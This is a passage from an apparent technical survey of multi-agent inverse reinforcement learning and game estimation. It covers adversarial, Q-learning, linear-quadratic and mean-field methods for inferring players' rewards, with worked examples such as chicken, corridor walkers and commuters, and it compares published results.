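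In all 6,000 of Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulated data sets, the updating converged to the same estimates from every starting point they tried, even random ones. It took a median of 4 to 27 rounds, depending on the experiment and starting point. Because the starting point does not have to be accurate, the method can also handle markets that differ in ways the observer cannot see. The simple logit regressions did nearly as well in most experiments, which suggests that smoothing the first-step estimates removes much of the bias. Updating helped most when competition was strong. With a true effect of 2, the logit-based estimates had a standard deviation of 1.11.

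However, the estimates can converge to the wrong answer. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, give an example in which the updated estimates may miss the true parameters however large the sample. They explain that procedures that iterate on best responses have difficulty converging to some equilibria, and the firms may be playing one of those. Dearing and Blevins, in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, later proposed a procedure that updates all players' behaviour jointly. They show that the estimates from every round are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the sample grows, and that further rounds don't change their large-sample accuracy.

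### Adversarial learning and the pseudolikelihood

Both kinds of estimator need a reasonable model of behaviour in every relevant state, which is hard to get when players move continuously through space. Yu and colleagues instead use neural networks in their method, multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL). The observer doesn't need to know how actions change the state, as long as the learner can practise in the game.

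They assume that the players follow a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game played once, the players take turns to revise their actions, and player $i$ chooses with probability

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})\ \propto\ e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i})},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rationality parameter. As in the logit best response model, each player responds to the others' latest actions, and the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. For a game with many steps, Yu and colleagues start at the last step and work backwards, with Q-values in place of rewards.

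The joint distribution has no simple formula, so maximising its likelihood directly is impractical. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each player's probability given what the others did:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \approx\ \prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

Each factor of the pseudolikelihood depends on only one player's reward, so each player's reward can be estimated separately. As the number of recorded games grows, the pseudolikelihood equations provably have a solution that approaches the maximum of the joint likelihood.

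This substitution works well if the players' response rules all fit a single joint distribution, as they do when the players share the same reward. In competitive games the rules can conflict. Suppose that in each round of the running example, a randomly chosen player revises their action with $\lambda=1$. By the formula, the row player should use the first action 95% of the time when the column player is using theirs, and 12% of the time otherwise. But in a long record of joint actions, the row player uses the first action about 50% of the time in both cases, because the row player's revisions tend to create matches, the column player's tend to break them, and the two effects nearly cancel. Under the pseudolikelihood, the row player would look almost indifferent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be incompatible, and cite work showing that the mismatch is small when the rules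 are learned from a large data set. In this example the payoffs determine the rules, so more data would not help.

### The discriminator and the training loop

In practice, MA-AIRL learns through a contest between two kinds of network. Each player has a policy network $q_i$, which tries to play like the recorded player, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the two apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the record as

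$$D_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i}+q_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The function $g_i$ is the estimated reward. The terms with $h_i$ absorb the additions to each state's value that leave behaviour unchanged, so that these additions do not distort $g_i$.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policies play the game, and collect the results.
2. Adjust each player's $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that the discriminator separates recorded from generated play better.
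3. Improve each player's policy by reinforcement learning, with $g_i$ or $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$ as the reward.

Suppose a recorded player chooses an action 80% of the time in some state, and the policy network chooses it 50% of the time. If both reach the state equally often, the best discriminator has $e^{f_i}=0.8$ and $D_i=0.8/1.3$, or about 0.62. The policy's reward is $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ for choosing the action and $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$ for not choosing it. Training therefore makes the policy choose the action more often until it reaches 80%, when both rewards are zero. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, but $f_i$ still contains the logarithm of the player's probabilities, which gives $g_i$ its information about the reward.

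Song, Ren and colleagues had already used such a contest to imitate several players at once (*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2018). The discriminator in their method, MA-GAIL, lacks this special form. As the imitation improves, the discriminator's output approaches 0.5 for every action, so it no longer contains a usable reward. MA-GAIL therefore produces policies that an observer can use against similar players, but it does not recover the players' rewards.

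Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in three simulated tasks, using 200 recorded games of 50 steps each. In cooperative navigation, three players spread out to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, one player heads for a target while an adversary, who doesn't know which target it is, tries to push the player away. The table gives the linear correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over players.

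| Task | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 |

In navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high during training, while MA-GAIL's started high and fell, as expected of a discriminator that gradually loses its information.

The learned policies differed less. In navigation, the recorded players scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random play −391.3. In communication, both methods scored within 0.1 of the recorded players' −12.7. In keep-away, the original player scored −6.80 against the original adversary, −6.92 against MA-GAIL's adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's. A lower score here means a stronger adversary, so MA-AIRL's adversary did better than the one it learned from, although scores varied by about 0.3 between training runs.

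The correlations also come from play in the same game among the same kinds of players, so they do not measure whether the rewards are right for actions that only a different opponent would provoke. In Yu and colleagues' training loop, $g_i$ takes only the state and the player's own action as input, so it cannot represent how the value of an action depends on what the opponent does at that moment.

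### Inverse Q-learning without a discriminator

Adversarial training is often slow, because the policies and the discriminators keep changing in response to each other. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, remove the discriminator. Their method is MAMQL, which Villin and Dimitrakakis used as a comparison in their kitchen experiment. For each player it learns a Q-function averaged over the other players' current policies,

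$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}.$$

The Q-function gives the policy directly, and it also implies an average reward,

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_i(s').$$

Training then has a single objective per player, adapted from a single-player method called IQ-Learn:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{learned play}}\big(V_i(s)-\gamma V_i(s')\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded play}}\Big(\bar R_i-\tfrac14\bar R_i^2\Big).$$

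The first term keeps the value of the learned policies' actions low. The second term raises the implied reward of recorded actions, with a penalty that stops that reward from growing without limit. The method learns the other players' policies at the same time instead of in a separate first step.

Haynam and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two players collect gems of their own colour, or cooperate to collect purple ones worth six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver soup. In the third task, four cars negotiate an intersection. The table shows average rewards, which are per player for Gems.

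| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded players | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with all players' actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL needed 4,000 to 13,000 practice games, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the extended IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. Its learned rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones, measured by squared error. In Gems and at the intersection, MA-AIRL did worse than simply copying the recorded actions, though it had done well on Yu and colleagues' own tasks, so its performance may depend heavily on the task or the tuning.

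These gains are in speed and stability, and MAMQL still can't determine the rewards uniquely. To get a reward for each joint action, it fits a function whose average over the other players' actions equals $\bar R_i$. At the intersection, each of the four drivers has three actions, so each state gives three equations for a driver's 81 unknown rewards. MAMQL has to use a penalty on the reward function to choose among the solutions. None of the three tasks was purely competitive, and all the recorded players were simulated.

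### The reduction to $N$ single-player problems

Fu and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee with any single-player method. Their procedure, IESAR, estimates every player's policy from the recorded play, then runs the chosen single-player method once per player while holding the other players' policies fixed. They exclude the zero reward by requiring that method to be utility matching, which means that a policy that is optimal under the learned reward must earn at most $\varepsilon$ less than the recorded player under every reward function in some class.

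If the method satisfies this requirement, the recorded play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards in any stochastic game. For games played once, Fu and colleagues also prove that if the class of rewards is broad enough, the learned strategies together have at most $2N\varepsilon$ more regret than the recorded ones under any payoffs in the class, including the true ones. This is close to the condition that Waugh and colleagues imposed on predicted play. Fu and colleagues prove the regret bound by replacing the recorded strategies with learned ones, one player at a time, and showing that each replacement changes a player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof fails in most games with many states, because changing one player's policy also changes which states the others' actions lead to.

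Utility matching is hard to achieve when players randomise. In the running example, any reward that makes the 40% mixture optimal also makes always choosing the first action optimal, which an opponent could exploit. The single-player method therefore needs something like a bonus for randomising. If the bonus equals the entropy of the strategy, a reward that is 0.41 lower for the first action than for the second reproduces the mixture.

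Fu and colleagues tested IESAR on a 25-step version of keep-away. The larger of the two players' regrets averaged 0.067 with IESAR, 0.033 with MA-GAIL, 0.032 with plain copying, 0.011 for the recorded players and 41.3 for random play. They regard the three learning methods as roughly equivalent. But the player trying to reach the target scored −6.50 with IESAR, and within 0.1 of the recorded player's −3.84 with the other two methods. Low regret does not rule out a different equilibrium, and Fu and colleagues could only estimate regret by training each policy further, which may have missed some profitable deviations. The experiment gives no reason to prefer learned rewards to copying when the players stay the same.

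### Why learned rewards fail against new opponents

The usual reason for learning a reward is to predict what a player will do when something changes. Fu and colleagues use chicken to show how this can go wrong. In their version, both drivers get 0 if they swerve, a driver who goes straight alone gets 1 while the other loses 1, and a crash costs each of them 10. The record shows the row driver always swerving and the column driver always going straight. With rewards that depend only on the driver's own action, IESAR returned:

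| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Column driver | −0.233 | 0.267 |

The recorded play has no regret under these rewards, but the rewards no longer capture the conflict between the drivers. The row driver seems to like swerving and the column driver seems to like going straight, whatever the other does. If someone who always swerves replaced the column driver, the real row driver would go straight and get 1, but the learned reward predicts another swerve. If someone who always goes straight replaced the row driver, a column driver who follows the learned reward would crash into them.

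To describe rewards that avoid this problem, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. A learned reward $R_i$ satisfies it if, for every possible set of opponents' policies, the best result under $R_i$ is close to the best result under the true reward $R_i^*$:

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i^*(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } \pi_{-i}.$$

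The condition excludes the rewards learned in chicken. Against an opponent who swerves, the row driver's best payoff is 1 under the true reward but only 0.255 under the learned one. However, the condition compares only the best payoffs, not the actions that lead to them. Suppose a player has two actions that never appear in the record, one excellent against a certain new opponent and the other always bad. A learned reward that swaps their payoffs would satisfy the condition perfectly and still fit the record, but a player maximizing it against that opponent would choose the bad action.

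Fu and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain rewards that work against new opponents. One is to observe the same player with different opponents, as Villin and Dimitrakakis later did to separate selfishness from altruism. The other, which Fu and colleagues test, is to restrict the reward function until the observed behaviour determines it. The economists' entry models include such a restriction.

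The test of IESAR uses simulated auctions with four bidders, whose average valuations of the item range from 1 to 2. The observer knows the auction's rules and has to infer only each bidder's average valuation. IESAR recovered these valuations fairly accurately in first-price auctions, second-price auctions, and the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell several advertising slots at once. In first-price auctions, bidders gain by bidding less than their valuation, so the method had to correct for strategic bidding.

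Fu and colleagues then lowered the average valuations of three bidders by 1 in a first-price auction. The table shows the remaining bidder's average payoff before and after the change. The rivals adapt in every case, and the remaining bidder plays a new equilibrium strategy for the learned reward in every row except the one for copying.

| How the bidder chooses bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
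|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Learned valuation, known auction rules | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Learned neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against the new rivals, a bidder using the learned valuation earned 99% as much as one using the true payoffs. A bidder using the neural network reward earned 79%, slightly less than the 83% earned with the copied strategy. The network was flexible enough to fit the original auction without representing how winning and paying depend on the other bids.

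The valuation model started with the correct rules and had one number to learn, much as the strong covariance prior was based on true beliefs about football. Fu and colleagues did not test a model with an incorrect restriction. If a bidder also wanted to keep the item from a particular rival, the model would fit the higher bids with a higher valuation and keep predicting high bids after that rival left.

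## Simplifying the game near the observed play or for large populations

After a game is split into one problem per player, each problem is still hard to solve when the players move continuously, as drivers do, or when there are hundreds of players. For continuous motion, an observer can replace the game with a simpler one that approximates it near the recorded paths. For a large population of similar players, the observer can replace each player's opponents with a single distribution that gives the share of players in each state.

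### A linear-quadratic game around the recorded paths

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the rewards are quadratic. The players' equilibrium policies then follow from linear equations, solved backwards from the last time step. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, approximate other smooth games by games of this kind. Let $x_t$ and $u_t$ be small deviations from the recorded states and actions, and let $z_t$ hold both. The approximations are

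$$x_t\approx A_tx_{t-1}+B_tu_t,\qquad r_i\approx r_i^{0}+g_{i,t}^{\top}z_t+\tfrac12z_t^{\top}H_{i,t}z_t,$$

where $r_i^0$ is player $i$'s reward on the recorded path, and $g_{i,t}$ and $H_{i,t}$ contain the slopes and curvatures of the reward there. The players make mistakes, with probabilities that follow a logit formula like the one in quantal response equilibrium. The method has four steps:

1. At the last time step, solve a system of linear equations for the players' mean actions. Each player contributes the condition that no small change in their own action would raise their expected reward.
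2. Calculate how much each player's actions vary. The more sharply the expected reward falls away from its peak, the less they vary. Each policy is a Gaussian distribution.
3. Write each player's value as a quadratic function of the previous state, add it to the reward one step earlier, and repeat the first two steps there. Continue to the start of the path.
4. Compute the likelihood of the recorded actions under these policies, adjust the reward parameters to increase it, and start again.

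A small example shows the first two steps. Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each chooses a sideways position, $x_1$ or $x_2$, for the moment they pass. Walker $i$'s payoff is

$$-\tfrac12x_i^2-k\,e^{-(x_1-x_2)^2/2}.$$

Both would like to stay in the middle but dislike being close to each other, and the observer wants to know how much they dislike it, $k$. Suppose the recorded positions are 1 and −1 and the current guess is $k=2$. At these positions, the first walker's payoff has a slope of −0.46 and a curvature of −1.81 in their own position, and the slope rises by 0.81 for each unit that the other walker moves. If $a$ and $b$ are the two walkers' deviations, the equations are

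$$-0.46-1.81a+0.81b=0,\qquad 0.46+0.81a-1.81b=0.$$

The solution is $a=-0.175$ and $b=0.175$, so the approximate game predicts mean positions of 0.825 and −0.825. In the exact Nash equilibrium for $k=2$, the positions are 0.833 and −0.833. If walkers in many such encounters stay further apart than this, the observer should raise $k$.

The observer doesn't have to search for an equilibrium of the original game or train players in a simulator. For two players, Neumeyer and colleagues needed about 160 milliseconds to process 500 data points on one processor core, and 40 on a graphics card. They expect the computing time to grow factorially with the number of players. That seems too pessimistic, since each player adds only one block of equations to the linear system.

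One study compared a multi-player method with a single-player version that treats the other player as a moving obstacle. When two players crossed at an intersection and the only unknown was how much they wanted to avoid each other, the single-player version did nearly as well. It failed in a second test, where a follower was attracted to a leader, and the leader earned a reward when the follower reached a certain place. The leader therefore walked there to draw the follower along. A method that takes the follower's path as given can't learn the leader's reward, because the leader's actions appear to have no effect on that path. The multi-player method recovered parameters close to the true ones when all rewards were quadratic. When the attraction had a Gaussian shape, its estimates were biased but still predicted the play well.

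### First-order conditions as constraints

Sensors often miss part of the movement or measure it inaccurately, and these errors affect the inferred rewards when the observer expands the rewards around the recorded path. In the corridor, when $x_2=-x_1$, the condition that neither walker gains from a small step sideways gives $k=\tfrac12e^{2x_1^2}$. If the true position is $x_1=0.833$, then $k=2$, but if the sensor reports $x_1=1$, the observer infers $k\approx3.7$.

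Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, therefore estimate the true path and the reward parameters $\theta$ together. Their method solves

$$\max_{\theta,x,u,\lambda}\ p(y\mid x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x,u,\lambda;\theta)=0.$$

Here $y$ is the sensor record, and $x$ and $u$ are now the full path and the players' control inputs. The constraint $G=0$ combines the laws of motion with each player's first-order conditions, which require that no small change in a player's inputs would improve their result. The multipliers $\lambda$ measure how much a small change in the state would affect each player's result. The constraint links positions throughout the path, so the estimate can correct some of the noise and fill in quantities the sensor did not measure, such as speed.

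An older approach fixes the path first and then finds the parameters that come closest to satisfying the conditions. Like the inverse variational inequalities described earlier, this gives a convex problem if the rewards are linear in the parameters, and the observer can solve it separately for each player. Estimating the path and parameters together gives a nonconvex problem, because unknown parameters multiply unknown states, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Peters and colleagues start the search from the path that best fits the sensor record and obeys the laws of motion, which they find without considering the players' aims.

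One test compared the joint method with an older one on 880 noisy 25-second records of two simulated vehicles avoiding each other. Both recovered the true parameters from noise-free data, but the older method deteriorated quickly as noise increased. In 104 cases, its estimates produced a game that the solver couldn't solve, and the number rose to 218 when the sensor did not measure speed. The joint method had no such failures. It was also more accurate in a highway simulation with five drivers.

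*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023), an extended version of this work, applies the joint method while the drivers are still moving. In the highway simulation, the method uses the last 5 seconds of observations to predict the next 10. In the two-vehicle game, it predicted better from 5 observed time steps than the older method did from 15. One vehicle turned early to avoid a meeting that would happen only after the observations ended. The joint method includes those future steps in its constraints, so it inferred a modest dislike of closeness from the turn. The older method treats the last observation as the end of the game, so it inferred an extreme dislike and predicted that the vehicles would speed away from each other. The joint method takes longer to run, though the paper describes its running time as moderate.

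Recent work has extended the theory for games that are exactly linear-quadratic. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) bounds the error in the recovered rewards when the observer must estimate the policies from a limited number of paths. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) estimates the noise in the players' movements along with their rewards. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) adds constraints on the players and recovers the rewards with quadratic programmes. In experiments with real robots and no constraints, the recovered rewards also worked for robots that moved slightly differently, though performance worsened in proportion to the difference.

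### Searching for an equilibrium path

Some methods use the linear-quadratic approximation to find a new equilibrium path for each candidate reward. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extend the logit form of quantal response equilibrium to games over time with continuous actions and prove that its link with entropy bonuses still holds in these games. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already applied the maximum-entropy principle to games with any number of players.

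To compute the equilibrium, Mehr and colleagues guess a path, solve the linear-quadratic game around it, simulate the resulting play, and repeat from the new path until it stops changing. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$, they update one player's weights at a time by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\phi_i-\mathbb{E}_{w}\phi_i\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the players kept larger gaps than the model predicts, for example, the penalty for closeness rises. The algorithm solves the game again after each update, so this is the nested loop with a faster solver.

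In simulations of two players walking to their goals, the learned rewards produced a distribution of the closeness penalty much nearer to the true one than a single-player method did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.04 and 0.06 in two tasks, compared with 1.77 and 1.09 for the single-player method. With three players, the single-player method did better only on control effort in one of the tasks.

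Mehr and colleagues also used recordings of 87 real merges at one motorway entrance in China. They modelled the merging driver and the driver behind as players and treated the car in front as an obstacle. The table compares the recorded averages with simulations. They fitted the intelligent driver model, a standard traffic model, to the same data.

| | Recorded | Multi-player method | Single-player method | Intelligent driver model |
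|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance from merging car to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance from merging car to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The multi-player method predicted speeds most accurately. It predicted positions better than the single-player method and about as well as the traffic model. But it predicted distances least accurately, including the distance between the two drivers it treated as players. All three methods had larger errors in distance, which Mehr and colleagues attribute to greater uncertainty.

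All these methods rely on people choosing good reward features. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses information about the surrounding scene to model how the parts of a player's reward relate to each other.

### Where a local equilibrium misleads

A path can satisfy every player's first-order conditions without being an equilibrium. If both walkers stay in the middle of the corridor and collide, the slopes of their payoffs are zero for every $k$. But with $k=2$, each gets −2, and either could get −1.69 by stepping 1.18 to the side. The slopes are zero because the middle is the worst nearby position rather than the best. An observer who checked only the first-order conditions would accept the collision as rational and learn nothing about $k$.

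The approximation can also fail when someone departs far from the recorded play. The corridor has two equilibria, one for each side on which the first walker can pass. Suppose the record shows the first walker at 1 and the second at −1. A newcomer who is used to the other side then replaces the second walker and goes to 1. With $k=2$, the first walker's best response is to switch to −0.75, but the quadratic approximation around the recorded positions predicts that the first walker will stay on the same side and move out to 1.64.

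Neumeyer and colleagues ignore distant equilibria to keep the computation simple. As with the regret methods, this does little harm when the goal is to explain the observed play, but predicting new encounters still requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

The method of Peters and colleagues is also limited because it assumes an open-loop equilibrium, in which each player chooses a whole sequence of inputs in advance and takes the others' sequences as fixed. It therefore could not explain the player who leads a follower to a certain place, since the leader's movements would not affect the follower's inputs. Both Neumeyer and colleagues and Mehr and colleagues use policies that respond to the current state, so their players can anticipate one another's reactions.

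### Replacing opponents with a distribution

With 100 players and ten states for each, there are $10^{100}$ joint states. A mean-field game describes the population with ten numbers, the shares $\mu(s)$ of players in each state. Each player's reward $r(s,a,\mu)$ and chances of moving to another state, $P(s'\mid s,a,\mu)$, depend on these shares and on the player's own state and action. In this model, players are interchangeable and each has a negligible effect on the population, so adding players doesn't make the problem larger, whereas it does make payoff tables larger.

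A mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy $\pi$ and a sequence of distributions $\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots$ that satisfy two conditions. The policy must be a best response to the distributions, and the distributions must be the ones that result when everyone follows the policy:

$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s\mu_t(s)\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

One can solve the forward problem by alternating between computing a best response and updating the distributions, but this does not always converge, and there may be several equilibria. The inverse problem is easier because the observer can estimate the distributions from the recorded play.

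In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) infer a reward function from how social media users move between topics. They treat the population as a single decision-maker. Its state is the share of users on each topic, its action is a table of the probabilities of switching topics, and its reward is the average reward of all users. They represent the reward with a neural network and fit it to the recorded changes in the shares using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They report that the model predicted the users' activity considerably better than the alternatives they tried, and describe this as the first test of a mean-field game on a real social media population.

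However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that a population behaves like a single decision-maker only if its members cooperate fully. Suppose thousands of commuters choose between two roads. The first takes $10+cm$ minutes if a share $m$ of them use it, and the second always takes 25. An observer sees half of them take the first road and wants to infer the effect of congestion, $c$. If each commuter minimises their own travel time, both roads must take 25 minutes, so $c=30$. If the observer instead treats the population as a single decision-maker minimising the average travel time, $25-15m+cm^2$, the best share is $15/(2c)$, so the observer infers $c=15$ and concludes that no toll could reduce the average. But if $c=30$, moving half of the first road's drivers to the second would reduce the average from 25 minutes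 to 23.1.

### Inferring the reward of an individual

Chen and colleagues instead infer the reward of one representative player. They estimate the distributions $\hat\mu$ by counting how many recorded players are in each state at each time, then choose reward parameters $\omega$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\sum_t\gamma^t r_\omega(s_t,a_t,\hat\mu_t)\;-\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\gamma^t r_\omega(s_t,a_t,\hat\mu_t).$$

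This quantity is the negative of a single player's regret against the observed population. For each candidate reward, the algorithm computes only a best response to fixed distributions, working backwards from the last step. To get a gradient, it replaces the exact best response with a logit response.

Their theorem guarantees that the true parameters reduce the regret to zero with unlimited data, but any constant reward does too. Their claim that a unique equilibrium is always the best outcome for the population is false for the commuters, whose only equilibrium has half of them on each road, even though a quarter on the first road would be better.

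Chen and colleagues compared their method with the population-level one in five simulated games, each with 100 players and 50 time steps. In the investment game, for example, firms have ten levels of product quality and decide at each step whether to invest in a better product. Investment improves quality less when the market's average quality is already high. The recorded players followed a competitive equilibrium in three games and the best cooperative policy in the other two. Both methods represented the reward with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 64 units.

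They trained both methods on ten recorded plays of each game, then changed the rules for how players move between states. Under the new rules, they computed the best cooperative policy for each learned reward and compared it with the one for the true reward. The policy error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, summed over all states and time steps. The return is what the policy earns under the true reward. All results are averages over ten runs.

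| Game | Recorded play | Policy error, individual method | Policy error, population method | Return, true reward | Return, individual method | Return, population method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Competitive | 0.31 | 1.13 | −35.05 | −35.54 | −35.92 |
| Malware | Competitive | 0.41 | 1.47 | −18.06 | −18.52 | −19.15 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Competitive | 7.09 | 7.55 | 94.27 | 93.58 | 93.21 |
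| Virus | Cooperative | 1.54 | 1.89 | −1.17 | −1.61 | −1.55 |
| Left-right | Cooperative | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

The individual method had the smaller policy error in every game, but its advantage was large only in the investment and malware games. The returns differed much less, and the population method's were slightly higher in both cooperative games. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy errors were large but the returns were close to the best possible. One reason may be that the error measure gives every state the same weight, including states that players rarely visit.

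Chen and colleagues compared cooperative policies because a game can have several competitive equilibria but only one best cooperative return. Their test therefore doesn't show how well the learned rewards would predict competitive play under new rules.

The individual method also needs fewer recorded plays, because each play gives it 100 separate paths but gives the population method only one sequence of distributions. In a battle game between two teams of 64 players, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the individual method was more accurate when the players had their own rewards.

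Other methods apply techniques for one or a few players to mean-field games. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) uses adversarial training, as Yu and colleagues did for small groups. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) finds the most random policy that reproduces the average features in the recorded play and keeps the population's distribution constant. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) allows more flexible reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) covers players who care about their average reward per step instead of a discounted total.

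### Individual differences and small groups

A standard mean-field game gives everyone the same reward function. If half the commuters always preferred the first road and the other half the second, the shares would be the same as before, but a small toll might not change anyone's choice. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a shared reward function by adding a hidden variable that describes the objective behind each demonstration. The method can then learn from different tasks with a similar structure, without labels showing which task each demonstration came from.

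People may also differ in how much they care about others. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) uses a model that ranges from selfish players to a fully cooperative population, and recovers both the level of altruism and the cost of labour from noisy simulated observations. The commuter example shows why the two parameters can be difficult to separate. If drivers count a fraction $\lambda$ of the delay they cause others, the equilibrium condition becomes $10+(1+\lambda)cm=25$. Half the drivers take the first road whether they are selfish with $c=30$ or fully altruistic with $c=15$. An observer who could also time the journeys would know $c$ and could calculate $\lambda$.

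A mean-field model is also unsuitable for small groups, because it ignores each player's effect on the total. With 1,000 commuters and $c=30$, one more driver adds 0.03 minutes to the travel time on the first road, but with four commuters, one more adds 7.5 minutes. The distribution also doesn't record which players are in each state. A model that records only the share of airlines with low fares can't represent an airline that cuts its fares only when one particular rival does.
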